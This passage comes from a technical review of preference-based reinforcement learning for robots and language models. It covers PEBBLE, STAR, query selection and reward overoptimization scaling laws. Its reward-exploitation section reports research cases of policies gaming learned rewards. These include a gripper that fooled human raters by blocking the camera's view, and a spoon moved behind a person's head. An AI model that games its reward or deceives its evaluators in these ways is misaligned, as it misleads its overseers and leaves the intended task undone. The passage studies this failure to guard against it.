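Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and assume the arm goes on holding. With a reward of 0.8, the value settles at $0.8 / (1 - 0.9) = 8$, because the target is then $0.8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8$ again. With 0.2, it settles at 2. Suppose that lowering the cup has a value of 4 under the new reward model. The results are:

| Stored rewards for holding | Value of holding | Better action according to the critic |
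|---|---|---|
| All still 0.8 | 8 | Keep holding |
| Half 0.8 and half 0.2 | 5 | Keep holding |
| All relabelled to 0.2 | 2 | Lower the cup |

In the middle row, the algorithm scores new transitions correctly but does not rescore old ones. The critic fits the average reward of 0.5, and the arm still holds the cup in the air. A reward error of 0.6 per step becomes a value error of 6, or 60 with the more usual $\gamma = 0.99$.

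Relabelling has become standard in this line of work. The 2026 traffic-control study uses it with a different learning algorithm, again so that all the stored rewards come from one reward model.

### PEBBLE's results

The PEBBLE paper compares its method with Preference PPO, an updated version of the 2017 approach that uses a newer on-policy algorithm. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE was trained with 400, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, and Preference PPO with 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers.

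PEBBLE also matched SAC on six of MetaWorld's simulated arm tasks and did better than Preference PPO on all of them. But these tasks required between 2,500 and 50,000 answers. At the 3 to 5 seconds per query that the 2017 contractors needed, 50,000 answers would take one person 42 to 69 hours. These results are good evidence that off-policy training can work with a learned reward, but the harder tasks still needed far more answers than a single user would give.

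The researchers tested each part separately on the four-legged robot. Relabelling improved the results considerably, and exploring before the first query improved both the learning speed and the final performance. So the gain over the older method didn't come only from a more efficient learning algorithm.

Using answers from real people, PEBBLE trained a cart to swing a pole in circles with 50 queries, the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. The backflip had taken 900 queries in a 2017 study. The two studies did not measure the quality of their backflips on a common scale, so the 18-fold reduction in queries is only a rough guide to the improvement.

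### A moving target

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards immediately, but the critic's estimates adjust gradually. In the example, the value of holding starts at 8. Even if each update moved it all the way to its new target, it would fall to 7.4, 6.9 and then 6.4, and would need eleven updates to drop below 4. Real updates are much smaller, so the fall takes longer. Meanwhile, the policy is still learning from outdated values, and people may already be answering the next batch of queries.

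The critic also tends to overestimate values. It learns from its own estimates of future values, and the policy chooses actions with high estimates. Some of these estimates are high only by mistake, particularly for actions the robot has rarely tried, and the error then spreads to the critic's estimates for the steps that lead to those actions. In an ordinary task, the fixed reward eventually corrects such mistakes, but a reward model fitted to a hundred answers may be wrong about the same actions as the critic.

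One remedy is to limit the size of the rewards. The 2017 researchers rescaled them to a fixed average and spread. PEBBLE passes each reward network's output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, then averages the outputs of three networks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all true values therefore stay between −100 and 100, however the reward model changes.

It also helps to keep the policy from moving too far in one update, as on-policy algorithms such as PPO do. These algorithms collect new data for each update, so they have no stored rewards to correct when the reward model changes. However, they need more experience, which is easy to generate for text or in a fast simulator but hard to collect on a physical arm.

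Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, add two restraints to off-policy training. The first concerns the reward model. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the usual loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so training never has a reason to stop pushing them apart. STAR counts each answer as a $1 - \varepsilon$ vote for the chosen clip and an $\varepsilon$ vote for the other. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

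$$\hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B) = \log\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap is 2.2. Beyond that point, training pulls the scores back together.

The second restraint is a KL penalty like the one for language models. A language model's reference policy usually comes from earlier training and stays fixed, but here the algorithm has to build its own. It trains a second, more cautious critic, which estimates future values using only actions in the stored experience. The reference policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ comes from the cautious critic. The penalty discourages the main policy from relying on actions that look good only because they haven't been tried. As the robot covers more situations, the cautious estimates approach the ordinary ones and the reference improves.

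Bai and colleagues tested this with only 100 to 4,000 answers, depending on the task. A score of 1 in this table means the policy performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward.

| Method | Three locomotion tasks | Three arm tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| MRN | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| STAR | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic's values agree with people's answers. SURF, which trains on pseudo-labels, performed worse than PEBBLE in this comparison, although it was designed to need fewer answers. A reward model fitted to so few answers probably makes confident but wrong predictions more often.

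The teacher in these tests was a script that always answered correctly. B-Pref had found no benefit from training towards less certain labels, but it tested them as a remedy for wrong answers, whereas STAR uses them to prevent overconfidence about correct ones. There is also some evidence from real people's answers about the maze recordings in the *Preference Transformer* study, where Bai and colleagues' method scored 59 on average, against 49 for the Preference Transformer with the same answers. An algorithm that had the true reward also scored 59. The reward model doesn't change during this kind of training, so the result supports the two restraints in general but doesn't show that they help when the reward model is changing.

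### Queries about current behaviour

PEBBLE picks its queries from everything the robot has done so far. After a while, much of that is behaviour the robot no longer produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined PEBBLE with two common selection rules, choosing clips at random and choosing those on which the reward networks disagree, and found that both often select clips unlike anything the current policy does. If an arm has learned to bring the cup to the table, an answer about two ways of knocking it over improves the reward model for behaviour the arm no longer produces. The study's remedy is to ask about recently recorded clips. *Integrating task objectives for improved performance of preference-based reinforcement learning* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method also changes which stored experience the policy trains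 on, mixing recent experience with older data.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) present PoLiCER in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*. The method judges whether a clip is still relevant by how likely the current policy is to take the actions recorded in it, and favours clips with a high likelihood. If a clip contains ten actions and the policy would now choose each with a probability of 50%, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating the whole sequence. At 10% each, the chance is one in ten billion, and an answer about that clip would be of little use. Unlike a rule based on age, this method can keep an old clip that is still typical of the robot's behaviour.

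But when people are asked only about current behaviour, the reward model learns a small region very well and overfits its earliest answers, which leads the critic to overestimate values. PoLiCER monitors the critic's outputs for this and, when necessary, resets a reward network together with the critic that depends on it. The reset networks relearn from fresh weights, so early answers lose the extra influence they gained from being in the data longest. The reset also removes the leftover values that fade so slowly in the cup example. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed earlier preference-based methods across locomotion and robotic manipulation tasks.

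Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem through data collection. They argue that errors in the reward model do the most harm for behaviour close to the current policy's, because the next update will move the policy there. Their method has the robot explore nearby behaviour that the existing data covers thinly, and asks about a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips. It used both answers and experience more efficiently than the methods they compared it with. Both studies support keeping queries close to the policy as it changes, but not limiting them to what it currently does.

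The Bradley-Terry formula gives another reason to keep the comparisons up to date. Suppose two ways of carrying a cup have true scores of 6 and 7, and flailing has a score of 0. If people compare each carry with flailing, they prefer the first carry 99.75% of the time and the second 99.91% of the time. Detecting that difference would take thousands of answers. If they compare the two carries directly, they choose the better one 73% of the time, and a few dozen answers are enough.

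*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes a method for training language models in stages. Each preference label compares two answers to the same prompt, one from the policy being trained and one from a comparison policy. Each stage improves the reward by a fixed amount, even if the comparison policy is poor, and the resulting policy becomes the comparison policy for the next stage. The number of stages grows in proportion to the range of rewards, whereas using one poor comparison policy throughout can require a number of labels that grows exponentially with that range.

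*DAPPER* (2025) keeps the reward model fixed while each policy trains. It starts each round with a newly initialised policy, trains it until the reward levels off, and only then collects comparisons between this policy and those from earlier rounds. A separate network estimates how easily each earlier policy can be told apart from the new one, and the program favours pairs that are easy to distinguish. However, training a policy from scratch every round uses far more experience than continuing with the old one.

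### Preferences without a score

So far, every method has turned comparisons into a number for each step. Some consistent preferences can't be expressed that way. Suppose a person judges three ways for a robot to walk by position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three:

| Gait | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
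| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

Suppose gait B beats gait A on speed and stability, C beats B on position and stability, and A beats C on position and speed. A rater who prefers the gait that wins on more criteria will choose B over A, C over B and A over C, and no set of scores can match all three choices. Majority votes can produce the same kind of cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Training a reward model on such answers moves the three scores towards a tie, and which gait the policy learns then depends on small differences in the data.

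Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, do without the score. They use a function $M$ that takes two situations, each consisting of a state and an action, and returns a positive number if a person prefers the first, a negative one if they prefer the second, and zero if they are indifferent. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if no other policy $\pi'$ beats it on average:

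$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(z, z')\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi'$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are random situations from the long-run behaviour of $\pi$ and $\pi'$, where the probability of each situation is the share of time the policy spends in it. If $M$ is the difference between two rewards, this reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example, if all three wins are equally strong and the robot can switch freely, the solution is to spend a third of the time on each gait, because any single gait would lose to one of the others.

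Researchers had already trained language models on preferences without converting them into a score, and in short interactions those methods have consistently beaten maximising a reward. For long tasks, it was unclear whether the policy would have to remember the full history, and whether anyone could compute such a policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy that uses only the current state does as well as one that remembers the full history, although it may need to choose randomly between actions.

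They also show how to find it efficiently with a linear program. For a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the program has only 51 variables because it works directly with the shares of time. The obvious approach treats the problem as a game whose moves are all the possible deterministic policies, and here there are $4^{10}$ of these, just over a million. For larger problems, they give an iterative algorithm whose distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations, so halving the error takes four times as many iterations. They tested a version with neural networks on 13 long tasks.

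The proofs make assumptions that don't always hold for a robot. One is that the system ends up in a single set of recurring states under any policy. A cup that can break and is never replaced violates this, because the arm could end up with either a whole cup or a broken one for good. The proofs also assume that $M$ is known, but a robot would have to learn it from a few hundred answers, and a function of two situations is harder to fit than a function of one. $M$ also doesn't capture preferences about the order of events, because it compares single moments.

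The reward can also change without new human feedback. Against a fixed opponent, the average of $M$ acts as an ordinary reward, but that reward changes as the opponent improves.

### When people answer

The methods differ a good deal in when they ask for comparisons:

| Work | When the answers arrive |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | Throughout training, at a falling rate |
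| PEBBLE, simulated robots | In batches at intervals, after a period of exploration |
| DAPPER, robot skills | After each round's policy has finished training |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | In a few large batches, with retraining in between |
| InstructGPT, following instructions | Mostly before reinforcement learning begins |

Developers can fit the reward model to an existing dataset and then train the policy. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (2025) describes this fixed order as widely adopted and successful for chatbots. InstructGPT's developers could have repeated both steps with new comparisons as often as they liked. Some of their comparisons did come from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, but most came from models that had only learned to imitate written examples.

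A language-model developer can collect most of the human judgments early because the starting model is already competent and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Collecting them early also makes labelling easier to organise, because contractors can make tens of thousands of judgments in one project instead of waiting for each new version of the policy.

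When a robot learns from scratch, a person cannot give feedback on how gently it should set down a cup until its arm can bring one to the table. The person therefore has to give feedback in short sessions spread over a much longer training run, even though a few hundred judgments take only about an hour in total.

Hu and colleagues propose a three-phase schedule in which people stop answering queries before training ends. People answer all the queries in the first phase. In the second, a program adds its own comparisons, ranking trajectories by a simple measure of the task, such as whether the robot opened the door. The third phase uses only the program's comparisons. The schedule reduced the number of human answers needed and the damage from mistaken ones, and the researchers combined it with PEBBLE, SURF and MRN. It requires a measure that a program can check, and the last phase can refine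 only what that measure covers. If the measure records only whether a cup ended up on the table, the final comparisons do not train the arm any further to set it down gently.

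## How policies exploit errors in the learned reward

When people stop answering queries, nobody corrects the reward model, but training keeps pushing the policy towards behaviour that scores well on it, including useless movements that the model overrates. The result is *reward exploitation*, behaviour that scores highly but doesn't do what people wanted. The reward model's error may come from mistakes in people's answers, from a coincidental pattern in the compared clips, or from situations that none of the clips showed. Fixing one of these problems often does little to fix the others.

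### A gripper in front of the camera

In a case that OpenAI described in 2017, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects fooled the people judging it by placing its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A reward model could predict those people's answers perfectly and still reward the robot when it hadn't grasped the object.

The policy didn't need any notion of the viewers to learn movements that only looked like grasps. A flat video shows little about depth, and moving a gripper between the camera and an object is easier than closing it around the object. Once viewers prefer a few clips that look like grasps by accident, training makes those movements more common, and further comparisons from the same camera angle reinforce the mistake.

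OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, because a gripper in front of an object can look as if it is holding it. A second camera or a touch sensor might serve the same purpose for a physical arm, but somebody has to notice the illusion first. People who rate text can similarly be misled by answers that sound right but aren't. They can look up a fact, though, while someone watching a video can't see behind the gripper.

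A vision-language model used to judge success can make the same kind of mistake. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), one gave a robot a yes-or-no reward on a nut-assembly task. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often signaled success too early.

### A spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, removed human error to see what else could go wrong. They used three simulated tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get attempts of varied quality, they took a trained expert policy and made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. A scripted teacher compared every pair among 324 attempts, for 52,326 comparisons in total. They then froze the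 reward model and trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On Reacher, the failing policy earned 45 points under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned only 3 under the same measure. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the policy failed because that reward was wrong.

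The failing Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher reward, so the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. The arm could earn a much larger bonus by spinning faster than it ever had in the recordings.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position relative to the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. A simplified version shows the difference:

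| Spoon position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree on every comparison in which the spoon stays in front of the face. The policy trained on the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

### Why test accuracy misses the error

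Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. But those comparisons come from the same kind of recordings as the training data, so they contain the same coincidental patterns. Many are also easy to judge, such as an expert attempt against a random one.

Accuracy is also an average, so a rare error barely affects it, but reinforcement learning maximizes the reward and can exploit that error. Suppose a robot can make 10,000 different movements and the reward model is badly wrong about one of them. Only about one in 5,000 random pairs includes that movement, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. But if the reward model scores that movement highest, a well-trained policy will choose it every time.

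Tien and colleagues found that when the teacher's answers contained errors, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy trained worse policies than others with 98.5%. They also measured how far a learned reward was from the true one, on a scale where 0 means the two are equivalent. A larger network's reward was slightly closer than a smaller one's on the recordings (0.21 against 0.23), but further away in the situations that the trained policies visited (0.71 against 0.60). An engineer therefore has to judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does.

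### Giving a reason with each answer

Removing irrelevant measurements from a reward model's input can stop it from relying on coincidental correlations. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the Reacher model's input, the policy performed much better. This didn't help with the feeding task, because the true reward does depend on the spoon's position and the model had learned the wrong relationship between the two.

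Hiding too much information from the reward model also causes failures. A robot trained with a reward model that had no inputs describing the food brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and only 4% of attempts succeeded. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited inputs, so the reward model needed information that the policy didn't. For scratching, it helped most to add an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The reward model could have computed this from its existing inputs, but it hadn't learned to do so from the comparisons.

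People can also say why they prefer a clip. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short reason to a comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A network turns each clip into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a language model turns the reason into another list $\psi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

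$$\phi = \phi_{\parallel} + \phi_{\perp}, \qquad \phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi$$

The clip's reward is the sum of the rewards from $\phi_{\parallel}$ and $\phi_{\perp}$. Training makes the reward from $\phi_{\parallel}$ predict the person's choice and pushes the reward from $\phi_{\perp}$ to be equal for both clips. Differences unrelated to the stated reason, such as colour, then have less influence on the reward.

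One experiment tested this with a simulated arm and two cubes. The arm had to handle the larger cube, which was always red in the picking task and blue in the placing task. The colours were swapped after training. A reward model trained only on picking then chose the right clip 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Training on both tasks raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. When the models saw camera images instead of exact positions, training on both tasks gave scores of 17% without reasons and 71% with them. Because 17% is well below chance, the model without reasons must have been mostly following the colour.

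Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78% accuracy on picking, so people wouldn't have to explain every answer. But in this experiment a program wrote the reasons and always named the true cause, whereas a person may give a vague or wrong reason. The researchers also haven't tested the method on a physical robot.

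### Training a new policy on an old reward

A reward model can also fail because the comparisons it was trained on cover too few situations. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model together in the usual way, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch.

In one test on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, while keeping the number of scripted comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then used each one to train five new policies. When the original policy trained longer, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

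McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because a policy that improves quickly spends most of the experiment running well, so most of the comparisons show good running. The final reward model was therefore trained on few examples of how a robot gets from stumbling to running. The original policy learned to run with earlier versions of the reward model, but a new policy has to learn with only the final one.

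A learned reward that can't train a new policy is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse it with a better learning algorithm or another policy design. Someone who needs only the original policy can discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that produces such rewards has learned a policy rather than a reward function.

An ensemble helped in a second test, a grid with two rooms where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave very high rewards there by mistake. Among new policies trained on a single network, nearly as many did much worse than the original as did much better. Every new policy trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original.

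Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. If five networks make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically about 45% as large ($1/\sqrt{5}$). Averaging doesn't help if all five mistakenly give high reward to a spoon behind the head. Driss and colleagues found that the networks in an ensemble can be very similar, so the result from a small grid may not carry over to a robot arm.

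The more direct remedy is to show people the policy's new behaviour and ask for more comparisons, since policies can go badly wrong when all the comparisons come from the start of training. For example, a person who judges a spinning arm worse than a reaching one contradicts the Reacher model's mistake. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, adding comparisons that involved ten attempts by the latest policy in each round. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed poorly.

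In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had much more success on their version of Reacher, where a policy trained with 700 human answers, collected during training, nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The timing of the feedback may partly explain the difference, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Christiano and colleagues used people's answers to shape the reward from early in training, whereas Tien and colleagues kept adjusting a reward model and a policy that had already gone wrong.

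### How far a language model can move

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward exploitation in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted other reward models, most of them much smaller, to the labels. Finally, they trained policies to score well on the fitted models.

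As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score on the fitted reward model kept rising, but its true score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early benefit of training, and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors in the reward model take over. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, chosen here only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

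| KL divergence | 1 | 7.4 | 25 | 55 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |

At a divergence of 55, the policy is no better than it was before training, and beyond that it is worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores.

Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Robots have learned from far fewer, probably because their reward networks often take a few dozen numbers about joints and positions as input instead of arbitrary text. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons a robot needs.

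The main experiments had no KL penalty. Adding one made the true score level off sooner but didn't raise it at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty slows exploitation by keeping the policy where the reward model is more reliable, but it doesn't correct the reward model. A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

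Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further movement brings no more real improvement and risks exploitation. In the simplest case, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, only about doubles the useful divergence, from 6.4 to 12.6 (using natural logarithms).

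Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ over this range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Their formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score, even when a third of the labels were wrong. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the experiments support the limit on what can be learned from comparisons more strongly than they support a particular setting for reinforcement learning.

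### A penalty for robots

A robot controller trained from scratch has no useful starting policy for a KL penalty to keep it near, but a penalty could still keep it close to the situations in the comparisons. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish those situations from the ones a policy visited when exploiting the reward. They used the network's output to estimate the divergence between the two, and subtracted a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths helped, and performance became even worse. Like the reward model, the second network was fixed, so the policy could exploit errors in both.

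The changing reference policy in Bai and colleagues' STAR is more promising, but it can't detect that a familiar movement has the wrong reward.

Physics also makes a penalty on actions less reliable than a penalty on text. A small change in a language model's token probabilities barely changes the text it writes, but a robot arm that grips a cup slightly less firmly may drop it, which changes everything that happens afterward.

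Large pretrained robot models provide a policy worth staying close to. *RL's Razor* (2025), which covers language models and simulated robot tasks, reports that KL divergence from the original model predicts how much a model forgets when it learns something new. This is a good reason to limit how far a pretrained robot policy moves, but a policy that remembers its old skills can still exploit a faulty reward for a new one.

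Engineers can also combine the learned reward with one they already trust. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward learned from people's preferences and reasons to an ordinary task reward, so the robot is rewarded for completing the task as well as for moving smoothly and predictably. This limits the damage from errors in the learned reward if its weight is small enough.

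### Forgetting the original task

When people adjust a robot that already works, they usually compare only the behaviour they want to change. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) shows how retraining on these comparisons can damage the rest of the reward. The researchers took a reward model for closing a drawer with a simulated arm and retrained the whole model on 200 new comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. The retrained model gave high rewards only in a narrow region. A policy trained on it learns to avoid the left side of the drawer, but it may push against the table instead of closing the drawer. The researchers call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

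Their remedy freezes the original weights $W$ in each layer and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If a layer has 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W$ contains 65,536 numbers, while $B$ (256 by 16) and $A$ (16 by 256) together contain 8,192. $B$ starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until training begins. Because the correction $BA$ has fewer numbers to adjust, it is less able to fit a few new answers at the expense of everything else.

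The researchers tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person and now had to stay on one side of them. Each method had 20 attempts:

| | Small correction | SURF | Retraining all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near-collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average final distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF, which adds pseudo-labels, succeeded in two more attempts than the small correction but came close to a collision four times as often. The gap between 65% and 10% is convincing even with 20 attempts. A program answered the queries, but the researchers saw no difference when they gave the answers themselves.

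The correction can also learn too little. With 200 comparisons in the simulated drawer task, retraining all the weights did better on the new preference, while the small correction did better on the original task. With 400, the small correction did better on both. Marta and colleagues expect the small correction to be insufficient when the reward must change a lot.

### Hand-written rewards have the same problem

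Policies also exploit hand-written rewards, like the cup-carrying arm that stops a centimetre above the table, so errors in learned rewards don't mean that engineers should go back to writing rewards by hand. In a study by Pan and colleagues, cited by McKinney and colleagues, making an agent more capable sometimes raised its score on a hand-written reward while its true performance fell. Pan and colleagues chose rewards to illustrate the problem, so their results show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen in ordinary engineering.

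Tien and colleagues' table also makes hand-written rewards look better than they usually are, because the true rewards came from finished benchmarks. An engineer with a new task has to write a first version of the reward and find its errors.

An engineer can read a formula and see that it gives reward for a spoon behind the head, whereas the same error in a neural network may stay hidden until a policy exploits it. But correcting the formula takes someone who can express the goal in terms of the robot's sensors. Anyone who sees the spoon go past the mouth can give feedback to correct a learned reward, though one answer may not be enough.

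## Running the method on physical robots

The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head did no damage because both robots existed only in simulation. On hardware, the same mistakes could strip a gear or injure someone, and even harmless mistakes waste time. Researchers who want a policy for a real machine often train it in simulation first, start it from human demonstrations, or have a person stand by to take control. Training in simulation keeps the pairwise comparisons of 2017 largely unchanged, while the other two approaches tend to replace them with other kinds of feedback.

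### The cost of a step

Reinforcement learning from scratch often takes millions of steps. A robot arm that receives 20 commands a second needs 139 hours, or almost six days without a break, to carry out 10 million commands. If each attempt lasts ten seconds, that is 50,000 attempts, and after each one someone has to refill the cup and put it back. At ten seconds each, the resets would add 139 hours.

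Simulators and language models avoid most of this cost by running many copies at once:

| Setting | Steps per second | Time for 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| One physical arm | 20 | 139 hours, plus resets |
| 50 simulated drones | about 1,770 | 1.6 hours |
| A language model writing 1,000 answers at once, at 50 tokens a second each | 50,000 | 3 minutes |

The drone figures come from the Zurich study described below and include the time a person spent answering queries. The language-model figures are round numbers for illustration.

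An arm that learns from scratch also moves almost at random at first. It may ram the table or strain its joints, and its gears and cables wear even when nothing goes wrong. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, which introduced PREC, warns that collecting comparisons during training may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour in this early stage. A developer can delete a language model's bad answer before anyone reads it, and a simulator can restore a broken cup, but a physical robot can do permanent damage.

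Giving 700 answers takes about an hour, but the questions are spread throughout training, so someone has to be available for days. *Residual Reward Models* describes frequent queries as a significant bottleneck for experiments on real robots. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* rules out PPO for real robots because the algorithm needs too much experience.

### An acrobatic drone

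At the University of Zurich, Merk, Geles and colleagues taught a small four-rotor drone to fly powerloops, which are consecutive vertical loops. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, they trained the policy entirely in simulation, where a crash damages no hardware. Training took 30 million steps across 50 simulated drones. One real drone, receiving 50 commands a second, would have needed 167 hours in the air to complete that many steps.

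Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), changes how the reward model predicts a person's answer. Five networks each predict a reward for every step. REC treats the step's reward as uncertain, with a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are those of the five predictions. For a whole clip, the means add up to $\mu$, and the squared standard deviations add up to $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is

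$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Take the two cup clips from earlier, with total rewards of 1.6 and 0.6. If the networks mostly agree and $\sigma$ is 0.4 for each clip, the formula gives A a 96% chance. If they disagree and $\sigma$ is 1.5, the chance falls to 68%. The Bradley-Terry formula would give 73% in both cases, because it uses only the difference in score.

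The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A network that overrates one moment of a loop probably overrates the next one too, so the real uncertainty about a clip is likely larger than REC estimates.

Three additions keep the uncertainty useful. A term in the loss keeps the average disagreement near a chosen level, because the networks could otherwise converge on identical predictions. The policy's reward includes a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, so the drone tries manoeuvres whose predicted rewards are uncertain. Before each retraining, the program tests every network on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from fresh weights.

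A scripted teacher supplied the 1,000 labels for the main comparison. It read a hand-written reward that favoured speed around a target circle and penalised leaving the circle's plane and making jerky commands. The table gives the score under that reward, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the hand-written reward | 432 | 191 |
| Preference PPO, the earlier method | 239 | 158 |
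| With the new probability formula | 281 | 187 |
| With the formula and the exploration bonus | 154 | 174 |
| With the formula, bonus and restarts (REC) | 382 | 81 |

REC therefore reached 88.4% of the score of the policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. The lead is large, but three runs with this much variation are weak evidence of its exact size and even weaker evidence of how much each part contributes. For example, the bonus appears to hurt performance without the restarts, but the difference could be due to chance. Many runs never got beyond the first half-flip. *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that this variation kept the researchers from showing statistical significance across all conditions.

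In a separate run, one person provided all the labels, viewing 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and giving 1,000 usable answers. The run took 4 hours 43 minutes, including the labelling. The same person also chose which saved version of the policy to fly, because the researchers assumed that no true reward was available to rank the versions.

Leaving out ties, this person's choices matched the hand-written reward in 60.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Merk and colleagues take this as evidence that the hand-written reward misses much of what people value in a manoeuvre, such as timing and smoothness. That is plausible, and the policy trained on the person's answers did learn the powerloop, so the answers weren't just noise. But the figure comes from one person and one reward formula. The program also chose many of the pairs because its networks gave conflicting predictions about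 them, and the two options in such pairs are often close in quality. Without asking the person the same questions twice, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the reward and how much from inconsistent answers.

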